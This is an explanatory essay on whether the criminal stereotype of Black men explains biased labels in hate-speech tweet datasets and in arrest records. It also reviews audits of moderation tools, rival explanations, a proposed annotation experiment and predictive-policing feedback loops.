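An invented example shows how a gender classifier's errors could create an apparent gender gap in hate labels. Annotators label 180 of 1,000 AAE tweets by men as hateful, and 180 of 1,000 by women. The classifier identifies the writer's gender correctly for 80% of the non-hateful tweets in each group. Among the hateful ones, it classes 171 of the men's tweets as masculine, but also 108 of the women's. The "masculine" group then contains 1,099 tweets, of which 25% are labelled hateful, and the "feminine" group contains 901, of which 9% are. Precision is 75% for the masculine group and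 81% for the feminine one. These figures are close to those that Maronikolakis and colleagues report, although the writer's gender has no effect on the labels in this example.

With precision in the high seventies, the true gap could be much larger than the published one, or there could be no gap. Maronikolakis and colleagues also measured precision on general tweets, most of them in SAE, and the classifier may do worse on AAE.

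Errors in identifying dialect raise the same problem, because the same swear words can influence both the Blodgett model's classifications and the annotators' labels. The model can also classify mockery of AAE as AAE itself. Davidson and Bhattacharya found a racist imitation of Black speech among the tweets typical of their AAE-heavy topic. An annotator who labels such a tweet hateful is right, but the tweet still counts towards the share of "AAE" tweets labelled hateful. A study of writers who had stated both their race and their gender would avoid most of these problems. The survey that Sap and colleagues used shows that researchers can collect self-reported race.

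### Moderation tools in 2025 and 2026

The tweet datasets are old, and platforms have since changed their tools. For years, one of the most widely used was Perspective API, a free Google service that scores the toxicity of text. In December 2018, Sap and colleagues found that its scores correlated with African American English (AAE) at 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset. In general tweets, the scores correlated with AAE at only 0.06 and with the writer's stated race at 0.04. The tool's racial disparity was therefore much smaller on everyday tweets than on datasets containing a lot of abuse.

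Those figures may no longer hold. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Google retrained the model without publishing a record of each change. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. Google also never documented who had labelled the training data, so outsiders could measure the disparities but not trace their source. The service closes at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to check its scores.

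Many audits of commercial tools test how they treat text about a group rather than text written by its members. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to Perspective API. They found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" and wrongly flagged content about Black people, replies to hate speech and reclaimed slurs. These mistakes could silence Black users who write about race in any dialect, but the study doesn't show how the services treat AAE. The Annenberg School for Communication describes a comparison of seven systems that also focused on the targets of hate speech. Some systems flagged content that others accepted, so a result for one tool may not apply to another.

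Ghimire ran the open toxicity model toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. Tweets in African American English scored 8.8 times as high as the others for "identity hate" (0.046 against 0.005), but only 1.3 times as high for "threat", the smallest ratio of the six categories. The small gap for "threat" fits poorly with the idea that the model has learned that Black men are dangerous. However, Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless, and the model's makers now recommend a newer model.

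Newer systems are often language models that follow a written policy. Törnberg found that 18 of 19 language models rated AAE text as more toxic than matched SAE text, by 0.09 on average. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such systems, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing the n-word or one of two other slurs. The systems had to distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses, and at least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems agreed least with these judgements on the n-word. On a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best scored 0.04.

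One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. Its makers designed it to check conversations with chatbots, so this was not its intended use. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions helped some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma improved the most, but only because it became more lenient with both kinds of post.

The test was harder for the systems than for the human judges, because the researchers told the judges to assume that the writer belonged to the group, and a moderation tool that receives only the text lacks this information. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are no longer the latest, and only 100 of the posts contained the n-word. Still, that word, which accounts for much of the disparity in the 2017 and 2018 datasets, is the one the systems still handle worst. None of these audits compares Black men's posts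 with Black women's, so the evidence on gender still comes from labels that crowdworkers gave to tweets almost a decade ago.

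## Whether criminalisation explains the labels on tweets

Kim and colleagues present the link with criminalisation as a prediction. They took from social science the hypothesis that annotators would label tweets in Black men's language "hateful" more often than other tweets, and the Founta dataset fitted it. A successful prediction supports a theory only if rival theories wouldn't have predicted the same thing. It also helps to know how the cause could have reached the effect, because the annotators of the Davidson and Founta datasets saw no details of the writer. To say that the criminal stereotype explains their labels, one needs four premises:

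1. The annotators held the stereotype, or knew it well enough to be affected by it.
2. The words of a tweet led them to think that a Black man had written it.
3. Thinking so made them more likely to choose "hateful" or "abusive".
4. No other explanation accounts for the labels as well.

The first three multiply. Let *q* be the share of annotators who take the writer for a Black man, *s* the share of those whom the stereotype affects, and *d* the increase in their chance of choosing "hateful". If one annotator labels each tweet, the stereotype raises the labelling rate by

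*q* × *s* × *d*

In the Founta dataset, the "hateful" rate for masculine tweets was 22 percentage points higher in African American English (AAE) than in Standard American English (SAE). If half the annotators pictured a Black man and the stereotype affected half of those, the stereotype would have to raise their chance of choosing "hateful" by about 90 points to produce the whole gap. This estimate is rough because combining several annotators' votes can enlarge a shift. But if each premise is even modestly weak, the stereotype can have only a small effect on the labels.

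### Whether the annotators held the stereotype

Nobody measured what the annotators of either dataset believed about Black men and crime. The surveys and experiments described earlier make it likely that most Americans at least know the stereotype, and knowing it may be enough to affect a judgement. But only about 10% of the people who labelled the Founta tweets were in the United States, and almost half were in Venezuela.

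This is a problem for the explanation, because the Founta dataset provides the best evidence of a special bias against Black men. The history of convict leasing, the Los Angeles newscasts and the shooting experiments all concern Americans. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) recruited only Americans for their annotation studies because perceptions of race differ so much between countries. American films and music could have carried the stereotype abroad, and Venezuelans may have similar stereotypes of their own, but somebody would have to show that either affected the labels.

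### What a tweet reveals about its writer

People who read an ordinary sentence are often unsure of the writer's race or ethnicity. In *Written standard sentence materials convey social information*, participants read standard test sentences and sentences from Reddit, and said whether they would be fairly certain of the writer's race or ethnicity if they had to guess. They said yes about 17% of the time for the test sentences and 18% for the Reddit ones. Of 130 participants, 21 said no to all 160 sentences and another 13 said yes only once.

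Those sentences weren't chosen for their dialect, and readers probably find AAE much more revealing. Spoken AAE certainly seems to be revealing. *Sounding Black* describes research in which people heard recorded voices and picked adjectives to describe the speakers. Voices that sounded more stereotypically Black activated racial stereotypes. The 14 stereotypical adjectives included "criminal", "hostile" and "aggressive", but also "athletic", "rhythmic" and "poor". The researchers scored only the overall share of stereotypical adjectives, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that listeners thought of crime. Tweets also lack a voice's accent and pitch.

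Gender is a bigger problem. An American who reads "he be driving" may well think of a Black writer, but the grammar is the same whether a man or a woman wrote it. Even programs trained to guess gender from wording often get it wrong. People may be better at this, but no study of these datasets asked annotators whom they pictured. The second premise is therefore plausible for "Black" but has almost no direct support for "man".

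### What happened when researchers named the writer's race

Sap and colleagues came closest to testing the third premise, in an experiment published in 2019. They asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw a program's guess at the dialect, with a note that dialect is strongly associated with race. A third group saw the tweet and the writer's likely race, such as Black, as inferred by the program. Five workers in each group judged each tweet, and about three-quarters of the workers were white.

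The table gives the results for the tweets in AAE. To calculate the means, the researchers counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

| What workers saw | Workers | "Yes, offensive to anyone" | Mean, to anyone | "Yes, offensive to me" | Mean, to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 110 | 42.5% | 0.55 | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Tweet and dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 0.44 | 23.2% | 0.30 |
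| Tweet and likely race | 81 | 30.1% | 0.44 | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Pointing out the writer's race lowered the ratings, but it should have raised them if the thought of a Black writer makes a tweet seem more hostile. All the reductions were statistically significant except the small one in how offensive workers themselves found the tweets when they saw the dialect.

The workers who saw only the tweet may have already guessed that the writers were Black. If so, the extra line gave the other groups little new information, and something else must have lowered those groups' ratings. If the workers hadn't guessed, the criminal stereotype can't have raised their ratings. This matters because the original annotators worked under much the same conditions. Some workers probably guessed and others didn't, but neither case supports the stereotype account.

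The instructions could also have lowered the ratings. Workers who saw the writer's likely race also read that certain words, such as the n-word in its "-a" form, "are considered harmless when spoken by Black folks". They also saw worked examples. Both examples by Black writers were marked "not toxic", including one with the n-word, while most of those by white writers were marked "toxic". On the same page, workers read that the researchers might limit how many future tasks they could do if their answers were "very different from what we're looking for", so those who wanted more tasks had a financial reason to rate Black writers' tweets leniently.

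The experiment therefore varied at least two things together: what workers knew about the writer and what the researchers told them about the words. This makes it a much weaker test of the stereotype than of a remedy. Sap and colleagues present it as a test of a remedy, and it works well as one because a team that wants fewer false labels can give its annotators the same instructions.

Someone who still thinks that the stereotype raises ratings can defend the idea in two ways.

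The first defence is that naming the race changed what the words meant. A white stranger who greets someone with the n-word is probably being racist, whereas a Black man who greets a friend with it probably isn't. This effect could have been large enough to hide a smaller opposite effect. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes how hard the word is to judge without knowing the speaker's race. The researchers told annotators not to infer anything about a speaker's identity, but whether one recording was toxic depended on whether the speaker meant the word as an insult or as a reclaimed term.

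This defence is reasonable and could be checked. If reinterpretation caused the whole reduction, ratings should have fallen for tweets with the n-word or words ending in "-ass" and stayed the same for the rest. If the stereotype also affected the ratings, it should have raised them for the other tweets. Sap and colleagues published only the averages for all the AAE tweets, which would hide a rise in some ratings if others fell.

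*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* provides some indirect evidence on the n-word. Among tweets containing its "-a" form, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset marked 64.5% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech and 57.8% of the Black-aligned ones. If annotators had found the word more hateful when the rest of the tweet suggested a Black writer, the classifier should have marked a higher share of the Black-aligned tweets. The small difference suggests that some annotators recognised the dialect and made allowances for it, although other words in the tweets could also explain the difference.

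The second defence, which Sap and colleagues mention, is that people don't want to look prejudiced. A worker who reads "likely Black/African American" knows that race is under discussion and may become careful, whereas the original annotators had no such warning. On this view, the stereotype influences people who are only vaguely aware of race, until a researcher mentions it.

That could be true, and the shooting experiments make it somewhat plausible, because participants there had too little time to be careful. But it only explains why the experiment might have missed an effect, not why we should think the effect exists, and it still requires workers to have pictured Black writers without being told. The published results can't separate this defence from the first one. When workers saw the writer's likely race, their own offence fell by about a quarter and their estimate of other people's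 offence fell by a fifth. A wish to look unprejudiced should mainly affect the answer about oneself, but the two reductions are too similar to be strong evidence either way.

Participants in the experiment were also told nothing about gender, and they were asked about offensiveness, while Kim and colleagues base their claim on the label "hateful". The results could be accurate for Black writers in general and still miss something specific to Black men.

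### Racist beliefs and ratings of the dialect

Another way to test the third premise is to compare annotators. If prejudice raises the ratings of AAE, more prejudiced annotators should give it higher ratings.

In the first of two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were in AAE without swearing, five contained swear words but no AAE, and five were racist towards Black people. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including those on the Modern Racism Scale, such as whether discrimination is no longer a problem and whether minorities have become too demanding.

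People who scored higher for racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the AAE posts racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, so racist beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in these ratings. Racist beliefs had no significant association with how offensive people found the posts. The method could detect strong associations. For the posts that were racist towards Black people, the correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings was −0.574, which corresponds to about a third of the variation.

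The second study was more like ordinary annotation. 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. The 270 posts in AAE came from the Founta dataset and could contain swearing or slurs. Here racist beliefs had a positive but not quite significant association with offensiveness (a coefficient of 0.133). The associations were about the same size, but significant, for conservative politics (0.143) and traditionalism (0.137), which means valuing obedience, self-restraint and respect for elders.

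Prejudice may still matter more than these results suggest. Most participants scored low on the racism scale, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores vary little. In the first study, the AAE posts were so harmless that prejudiced people may have had little to exaggerate. The scale also measures resentment and denial of discrimination, whereas the criminal stereotype is about danger. Someone can believe that minorities demand too much without finding Black men frightening, or the other way round. Racist beliefs also correlated with conservative politics at 0.70, so it is hard to tell which of the two affects a rating.

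Among the AAE posts that contained the "-a" form of the n-word, conservative participants gave much higher ratings for racism (a coefficient of 0.465). An annotator who thinks that such a post is racist has a straightforward reason to label it "hateful", because the Founta definition covers hatred of a group on the basis of race. Sap and colleagues suggest that some people regard any mention of race as racist, and describe this as a form of "colorblind racism". If so, prejudice could contribute to the "hateful" labels without the annotator imagining a criminal, or even a man.

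Black and white participants in the first study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. Other research on annotators' race has had inconsistent results. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that Black participants rated the same comments as more offensive than any other racial group did. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), non-Black participants rated content about Black people as more toxic than Black participants did, perhaps because they were anxious not to overlook racism. Neither result is about AAE, and the effect of annotators' race seems to depend on what they are reading.

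The similarity between Black and white participants is compatible with the criminal stereotype as an explanation, since Black participants showed racial bias in several of the laboratory experiments. But only 13% of the 641 participants (about 83 people) were Black, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

### Chicago residents and graduate students

In one set of studies, annotators had plenty of information about the writers. For *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) collected 1,851 tweets with images from 173 young people in Chicago who said on Twitter that they had some connection with a gang. They wanted to help outreach workers step in before an online argument led to a shooting. Annotators saw the text, the picture and a link to the original post. They marked a tweet as "aggression" if it contained an insult,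 a threat, a mention of physical violence or a plan for retaliation.

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues compared annotations by two Black Chicago residents with those by two graduate students in social work, one Black and one white. A local violence prevention organisation had recommended the residents, a man and a woman, for their knowledge of the area. The students could often see that the tweets came from young Black people, and 164 of the pictures contained a handgun. If outsiders tend to see young Black people as threatening, the students should have marked more aggression than the residents.

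The students found aggression in 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets, while the residents found it in 13.4% and 20.3%. In about 95% of the disagreements between the two groups, the residents saw aggression and the students did not.

Hand gestures account for many of the disagreements. The residents could distinguish a gang's sign, which shows membership, from the same sign pointed downwards, which insults the gang. The groups disagreed about 42% of the tweets with a hand gesture, compared with 19% of all tweets. Neither student knew what the gestures meant, so they rarely disagreed with each other about them, and adding more students would not have revealed the problem.

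Patton and colleagues also suggest that the two groups had different reasons to be cautious. If the residents missed a threat, someone they knew could die, while the students may have been reluctant to confirm a stereotype. In the terms used for the shooting experiments, the residents may have had a lower threshold for labelling a tweet aggressive, as well as better information.

The students aren't typical of crowdworkers, because they had chosen to work with young people of colour and had spent weeks learning how outsiders misread them. The residents, by contrast, received no definition of aggression, because the researchers wanted to learn how they would define it. The residents also worked quickly and admitted to some mistakes. Each group had only two people, so personal habits could explain much of the result. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that outsiders exaggerate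 the aggression of young Black people.

By the residents' standards, the students did exaggerate drug use. When the groups disagreed about whether a tweet picturing a joint concerned drug use, the students were almost always the ones who said it did. They also tended to see drug use more often than the residents in tweets with a handgun. A gun isn't evidence of drugs, so of all the study's findings, this one looks most like a criminal stereotype. But it rests on roughly 27 disagreements, and the students were the ones who saw drug use in about 70% of all disagreements over that label.

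Local knowledge can also lead people to see less aggression in tweets. In *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) used a related collection of Chicago tweets, 329 of which had already been labelled "aggression". When experts reviewed these again, they judged 39 (12%) controversial because they now doubted that the tweets were aggressive. One post cursed the state and the police and ended with a sad face. The experts decided that it mainly expressed grief, because the writer's loved one had just been arrested on a drug charge.

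The two Chicago results conflict less than they seem to. Patton and colleagues had everybody label every tweet, so residents could find aggression that the students had missed. Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review only the tweets already labelled aggressive, so their review could only remove labels. Together, the studies suggest that people who don't know a community miss some aggression and also see it where there is none.

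Zhong and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on these labels often relied on words such as "a" and "on". Adding "on" to a harmless tweet made the classifier label it aggressive about 5% of the time. So a system can flag young Black people's posts for reasons no annotator had in mind.

### Three other explanations

The fourth premise is that no other explanation accounts for the labels as well as the criminal stereotype does. There are at least three serious rival explanations, and more than one could be right.

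Annotators may not know that speakers of AAE consider a phrase harmless. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although the two mean the same thing and speakers of AAE understand both as neutral. An annotator could make the same mistake without any feelings about the writer. Some annotators may also mark AAE harshly because they look down on it as bad English. That would be prejudice against its speakers, but it wouldn't involve thinking of them as criminals.

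Annotators may understand a tweet and still object to the swearing. Jay and Janschewitz, in *The pragmatics of swearing* (2008), asked students to rate imagined scenes containing taboo words, and found that the acceptability of swearing depended on the word, the setting and the relationship between the speakers. An annotator who reads one isolated tweet knows the word but not the setting or the relationship. Non-native speakers' ratings of offensiveness also depended on their experience with English, which could matter for a dataset labelled largely in Venezuela. Among the Americans in *Annotators with Attitudes*, traditionalism correlated at 0.252 with finding swear words offensive in posts that weren't in AAE.

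A search for slurs, like the one behind the Davidson dataset, can produce a disparity between dialects even if annotators treat everyone alike. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, which was sampled differently, two users wrote 70% of the tweets labelled sexist, and one user wrote 99% of those labelled racist. A difference between dialects in that dataset may reflect little more than how those three people wrote.

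The table compares the four explanations with the main findings.

| Finding | Criminal stereotype | Unfamiliar dialect | Profanity norms | Slur-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators label AAE tweets "offensive" or "abusive" more often | Fits | Fits | Fits, if AAE tweets contain more swearing | Fits Davidson well, Founta only slightly |
| Most of the link between AAE and "hateful" in Founta disappears without the n-word | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits partly | Fits partly |
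| Masculine AAE tweets are labelled "hateful" more often than feminine ones in Founta | Predicted it | Needs an extra assumption | Needs an extra assumption | Needs an extra assumption |
| Pointing out dialect or race lowers ratings | Conflicts, unless workers hid their prejudice | Predicted it | Fits partly | Doesn't apply |
| Black and white participants rate AAE alike | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits | Doesn't apply |
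| Traditionalists find swearing more offensive | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Predicted it | Doesn't apply |
| SAE posts are labelled "hateful" more often in HateXplain | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Fits, if the source of the posts counts as sampling |

The n-word is the biggest problem for the criminal stereotype as an explanation of the labels. An annotator who feels threatened by an imagined Black man should judge all his ambiguous remarks more harshly, with or without that word. But in the Founta dataset, AAE is only weakly associated with the label "hateful" once tweets containing the word are excluded. The stereotype could explain the remaining association, but so could annotators misunderstanding other phrases.

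Unfamiliarity with the dialect is a better explanation on that point, since the n-word is the clearest case of a term that means something different to insiders. Its main weakness is that Black and white participants responded similarly, even though Black Americans are more likely to know the dialect. But the posts in that study contained no slurs or swearing, and knowing the dialect should matter most for posts that do contain them.

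Profanity norms explain the label "abusive" much better than the label "hateful", because Founta's definition of "abusive" mentions profanity and the definition of "hateful" doesn't. Perspective API seems to have learned similar norms. Its scores for AAE posts correlated more strongly with racism ratings given by people who believe in "correct" English than with ratings given by people who don't (the correlations differed by 0.14).

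Sampling explains a large part of the disparity in the Davidson dataset but not in the Founta dataset, because Founta and colleagues drew most of their tweets at random.

The gender difference in the Founta dataset is the best evidence that the criminal stereotype affected the labels. The stereotype is mainly about men, and Kim and colleagues derived their hypothesis from research on it. Rival explanations can account for the difference only with an extra assumption, for example that the tweets classed as masculine contain the n-word more often and those classed as feminine contain other swear words. This assumption would also explain why annotators more often called the feminine tweets "abusive".

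This assumption is easy to test because Kim and colleagues published their replication files. Anyone could control for the n-word in their regression for "hateful" labels. If the interaction between race and gender then fell to about zero, the evidence for a special bias against Black men in this dataset would largely disappear, and annotators' treatment of one word would be enough to explain the original result. If the interaction stayed the same, the stereotype would become a more plausible explanation, although errors in guessing gender would still be a problem.

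On present evidence, the three rival explanations together account for most of what researchers have found, and each has some direct support. The criminal stereotype may also have increased the number of "hateful" labels on Black men's tweets, but nobody has observed this effect.

### The missing experiment

Kim and colleagues recommended an experiment that would vary the language of the tweets. To test whether the stereotype explains the labels, researchers also need to keep the text the same while varying the writer's perceived race and gender independently of each other.

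Two studies have used parts of this design. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) had annotators judge the same text containing a reclaimed slur twice, once as though a member of the group had written it and once as though an outsider had. This isolates the effect of group membership, but it doesn't separate men from women. Hawkins, Roden and colleagues (2023), in *Race and gender intertwined*, varied both race and gender in two online experiments, where the person posting was a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. They argue that the combination affects how people perceive incivility. However, the posts were satirical and aggressive replies to harmful comments, which are very different from the casual banter that causes most of the problems in the tweet datasets.

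A suitable experiment would randomly show each annotator one of five versions of tweets from the Founta dataset: the tweet alone, or the tweet with a profile suggesting one of those four kinds of writer. A first name and a photograph would be better than a statement of the writer's race, because they would draw less attention to the purpose of the study. All annotators would receive the original Founta definitions and no advice about particular words. The main result would be the four-group difference used in the experiments on perceived threat, calculated here from the share of tweets that annotators label "hateful" with each profile.

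The four explanations predict different results. If the criminal stereotype affects labels, the difference should be positive, especially for ambiguous tweets without the n-word. If annotators misunderstand reclaimed words, a Black profile should lower the ratings of tweets that contain them, with little difference between men and women. If annotators apply the same norms about profanity to everybody, the profile should have little effect. If the disparity between dialects comes from slur-based sampling, the profile should also have no effect, but the disparity should shrink in a random sample of tweets. Researchers would need to analyse tweets with and without the n-word separately, because a Black profile could make that word seem less hateful and other swearing more hateful.

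The experiment would have to be large, but it would be feasible. About 5% of Founta tweets are labelled "hateful". To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points, researchers would need roughly 3,700 independent judgements for each of the four profiles, or about 15,000 in all. They would need more in practice, because judgements by the same person aren't independent. Sap and colleagues collected about 20,000 judgements for their priming experiment.

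Showing annotators a profile with each tweet can test whether they react to the writer's race and gender, but the original annotators saw only the text. A separate group should read the tweets without profiles and say whom they imagine as the writer. If most of them imagine nobody in particular, the criminal stereotype can't explain much of the labelling, even if annotators react strongly to a photograph of a Black man.

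## Arrest records used as labels

Police create the label in an arrest record in the course of their work, and the developer of a prediction tool copies it from their files. Blaming the criminal stereotype for that label therefore doesn't require guessing whom an annotator pictured, which is necessary for labels on tweets.

### What the tools predict

American judges and parole boards use risk assessment instruments to decide on bail, sentences and parole. Developers build these instruments from the files of people released in the past. They label each person by whether police arrested them again within a set period after release, then fit a model that predicts this label from facts such as age and earlier arrests. The resulting score estimates how likely police are to arrest a person again, although officials want to know how likely the person is to reoffend.

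The best-known instrument is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had classed Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. Critics of the investigation replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Researchers then showed that a tool can't meet both standards if the groups' rearrest rates differ.

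*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, by Fogliato and colleagues, points out that much of this work treats the recorded outcome as the truth. A man counted as a "false positive" by ProPublica may have reoffended without getting caught. Where the prediction was counted as correct, police may have arrested the man for something they would have ignored in another part of town.

Other tools forecast crime by place. PredPol, for instance, uses the type, location and time of past crimes to predict where the next ones will happen. Chicago's police instead used an algorithm to list individuals. *To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, opens with Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on that list. A police commander came to his door in 2013 to warn him not to commit further crimes, although McDaniel had no violent record.

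### Involvement and selection

Criminologists have two explanations for racial disparities in arrests, and both can be true at once. Differential involvement means that groups offend at different rates. Differential selection means that police and courts treat the groups differently for the same conduct.

The earlier formula for labels separates them. Let *p* be the share of a group that offends and *t* the share of those offenders whom police arrest. If wrongful arrests are rare enough to ignore, the group's arrest rate *r* is about *p* × *t*, so

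*r*(Black) / *r*(white) ≈ [*p*(Black) / *p*(white)] × [*t*(Black) / *t*(white)]

The first ratio on the right is involvement and the second is selection. An arrest label is unbiased between the groups only if the second ratio is one. (Fogliato and colleagues warn that wrongful arrests may not be so rare, even for the most serious crimes.)

Most offences lead to no arrest, which leaves plenty of room for selection in arrest records. Baughman (2020), in *How Effective Are Police?*, estimated that police clear 62% of murders, 37% of aggravated assaults, 14% of robberies and 6% of burglaries, usually by arresting somebody.

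A racial difference in involvement in crime doesn't rule out criminalisation, as the probation rules in Rios's study showed. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) describes racial gaps in serious offending, stops and arrests, and closely links all of them to structural racism. Distinguishing involvement from selection therefore helps to assess whether the label is accurate, but doesn't explain why people offend.

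### Violent crime

Victims can describe offenders whom police never caught, so their accounts give an estimate of involvement that doesn't depend on arrests. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared arrests with a national survey of 151,055 households. The last two columns below, calculated from its percentages, compare Black and white people after adjusting for population size. "Serious" violence means rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

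| | Black | White | Black-to-white ratio per head | Same ratio, serious violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US population | 12.5% | 60.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Offenders described by victims | 28.9% | 52.2% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Offenders in incidents reported to police | 34.9% | 48.3% | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| People arrested | 33.0% | 45.9% | 3.5 | 4.5 |

For all nonfatal violence, the arrest ratio of 3.5 is the product of about 2.7 for involvement and 1.3 for selection. The ratio was already 3.5 among incidents that came to police attention, so the selection factor seems to come from which incidents people reported rather than whom officers arrested. For serious violence, Beck found no statistically significant difference between the Black shares of offenders and arrestees.

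The survey depends on what victims believe they saw, and the white participants in Oliver's experiments sometimes misremembered a white suspect as Black. However, in 67% of the incidents victims said they knew at least some of the offenders or had seen them before, which makes that mistake less likely. Victims gave no race or ethnicity in 14% of incidents. The survey can't cover murder, and drug offences rarely have a victim to interview.

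National averages could also hide large differences between places. Fogliato and colleagues looked for such differences in about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both listed as Black or white. Police arrested 56% of the white offenders and 42% of the Black ones, the opposite of what we would expect if police arrested Black offenders more readily.

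Much of this gap comes from where the incidents happened. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's figures.

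Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible reasons why police forces that deal with more Black offenders make fewer arrests per offence. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Both would be forms of selection, and both could result from criminalisation, since police may give poor protection to a neighbourhood they have long treated as criminal, and its residents may have good reason not to cooperate.

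This would leave Black offenders out of the data. A tool trained on Tennessee's arrests would tend to underestimate the risk of reoffending among people from Memphis. If its developers lowered Black defendants' scores to correct for presumed over-arrest, they would make that error worse.

These results don't show that officers treat Black suspects more leniently than white ones. When Fogliato and colleagues controlled for the details of each incident, the estimated effect of race was small for assaults and changed direction depending on which incidents they included. Being white typically raised the estimated likelihood of arrest when the victim was white, but raised it less or lowered it when the victim was Black. They conclude that such a model cannot support causal claims about race. They also cite a study by Lantz and Wenger, which found that when Black and white people committed a crime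 together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested.

### Drug arrests and prison

In 1982 the criminologist Alfred Blumstein devised a way to measure how far arrests account for the racial make-up of prisons. Let *A* be the Black share of all Black and white people arrested for an offence, and *P* the Black share of those in prison for it. Then

*X* = [*A* / (1 − *A*)] / [*P* / (1 − *P*)]

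If *X* is one, prisoners have the same racial mix as arrestees. A lower figure means that the Black share grew somewhere between arrest and prison. In Beck and Blumstein (2017), in *Racial Disproportionality in U.S. State Prisons*, Black people made up 33.1% of drug arrestees in 2010 and 47.8% of drug prisoners in 2011. The odds are 0.49 and 0.92, so *X* is 0.54. (The formula printed in the article has the fraction upside down, but its tables follow this version.)

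For murder, *X* was 1.04. Across all offences, weighted by the number of prisoners serving time for each, it was 0.80 in 1979, 0.76 in 1991 and 0.70 in 2011. The drop between 1979 and 1991 came largely from drug cases, which grew from 5% to 20% of state prisoners. Other researchers had estimated 0.55 for 2008. Beck and Blumstein got 0.71 for that year, mainly because they allowed for a mismatch in the records. Hispanic people are usually recorded as white in arrest files but often put in a separate category in prison files.

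The method does not test whether arrests are biased. If police arrested Black drug users at three times the rate of white users who behaved identically, and courts then treated every arrestee alike, *X* would be exactly one and arrests would seem to "account for" the whole disparity. The low figure for drugs therefore reflects a disparity that arises after arrest, in addition to any bias in the arrests.

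There is good reason to suspect such a bias in drug arrests, because Black and white Americans use drugs at about the same rate, as Forman's account of Alexander's argument noted. If use is a fair guide to offending, the involvement ratio is close to one and nearly the whole disparity in drug arrests is selection. Use is an imperfect guide, because someone who sells drugs on a street corner commits more offences, and more visible ones, than someone who takes them at home. Still, victims' reports match arrests for violent crime, and no comparable match exists for drugs.

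Police decisions may also contribute to the racial gap in outcomes after arrest. Judges often consider a defendant's record when they choose between probation and prison, so a man with several minor arrests may go to prison for an offence that would get someone else probation. Risk assessment instruments use the same history to predict rearrest, so police decisions about whom to arrest can affect both the label and the inputs used to predict it.

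### How patrols keep a disparity in place

Police are unusually free to choose where to look for drug offences, since there is seldom a victim to report them. A hypothetical example shows what can happen when a forecast guides that choice. Two districts each have 100 drug offences a year, and each patrol detects one offence a year in its district. With 20 patrols in the first district and 10 in the second, police record 20 of the 100 offences in the first and 10 of the 100 in the second.

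A model trained on these records ranks the first district as twice as risky. The police chief divides the 30 patrols in proportion to the forecast, which again puts 20 in the first district and 10 in the second. The next year's records again show 20 offences and 10, so the forecast looks accurate every year, although the two districts have the same amount of crime. An offender in the first district is also twice as likely to acquire a record. If most people there are Black and most people in the second district are white, arrests will show a racial disparity even if no officer now on patrol is prejudiced.

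The rule behind the example is

next year's patrol ratio = this year's patrol ratio × (offences in first district / offences in second)

If the two districts have equal offending, whatever ratio the police start from will last indefinitely without growing. Other rules for placing patrols could make it grow. If the chief sent all 30 patrols to the top-ranked district, the records would show 30 offences there and none in the other.

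Reports from the public counteract the loop. If residents of each district reported ten more offences, the totals would be 30 and 20. The chief would assign 18 and 12 patrols, and the gap would slowly close. The loop should therefore be strongest for offences that only patrols discover, and weaker for burglary or assault.

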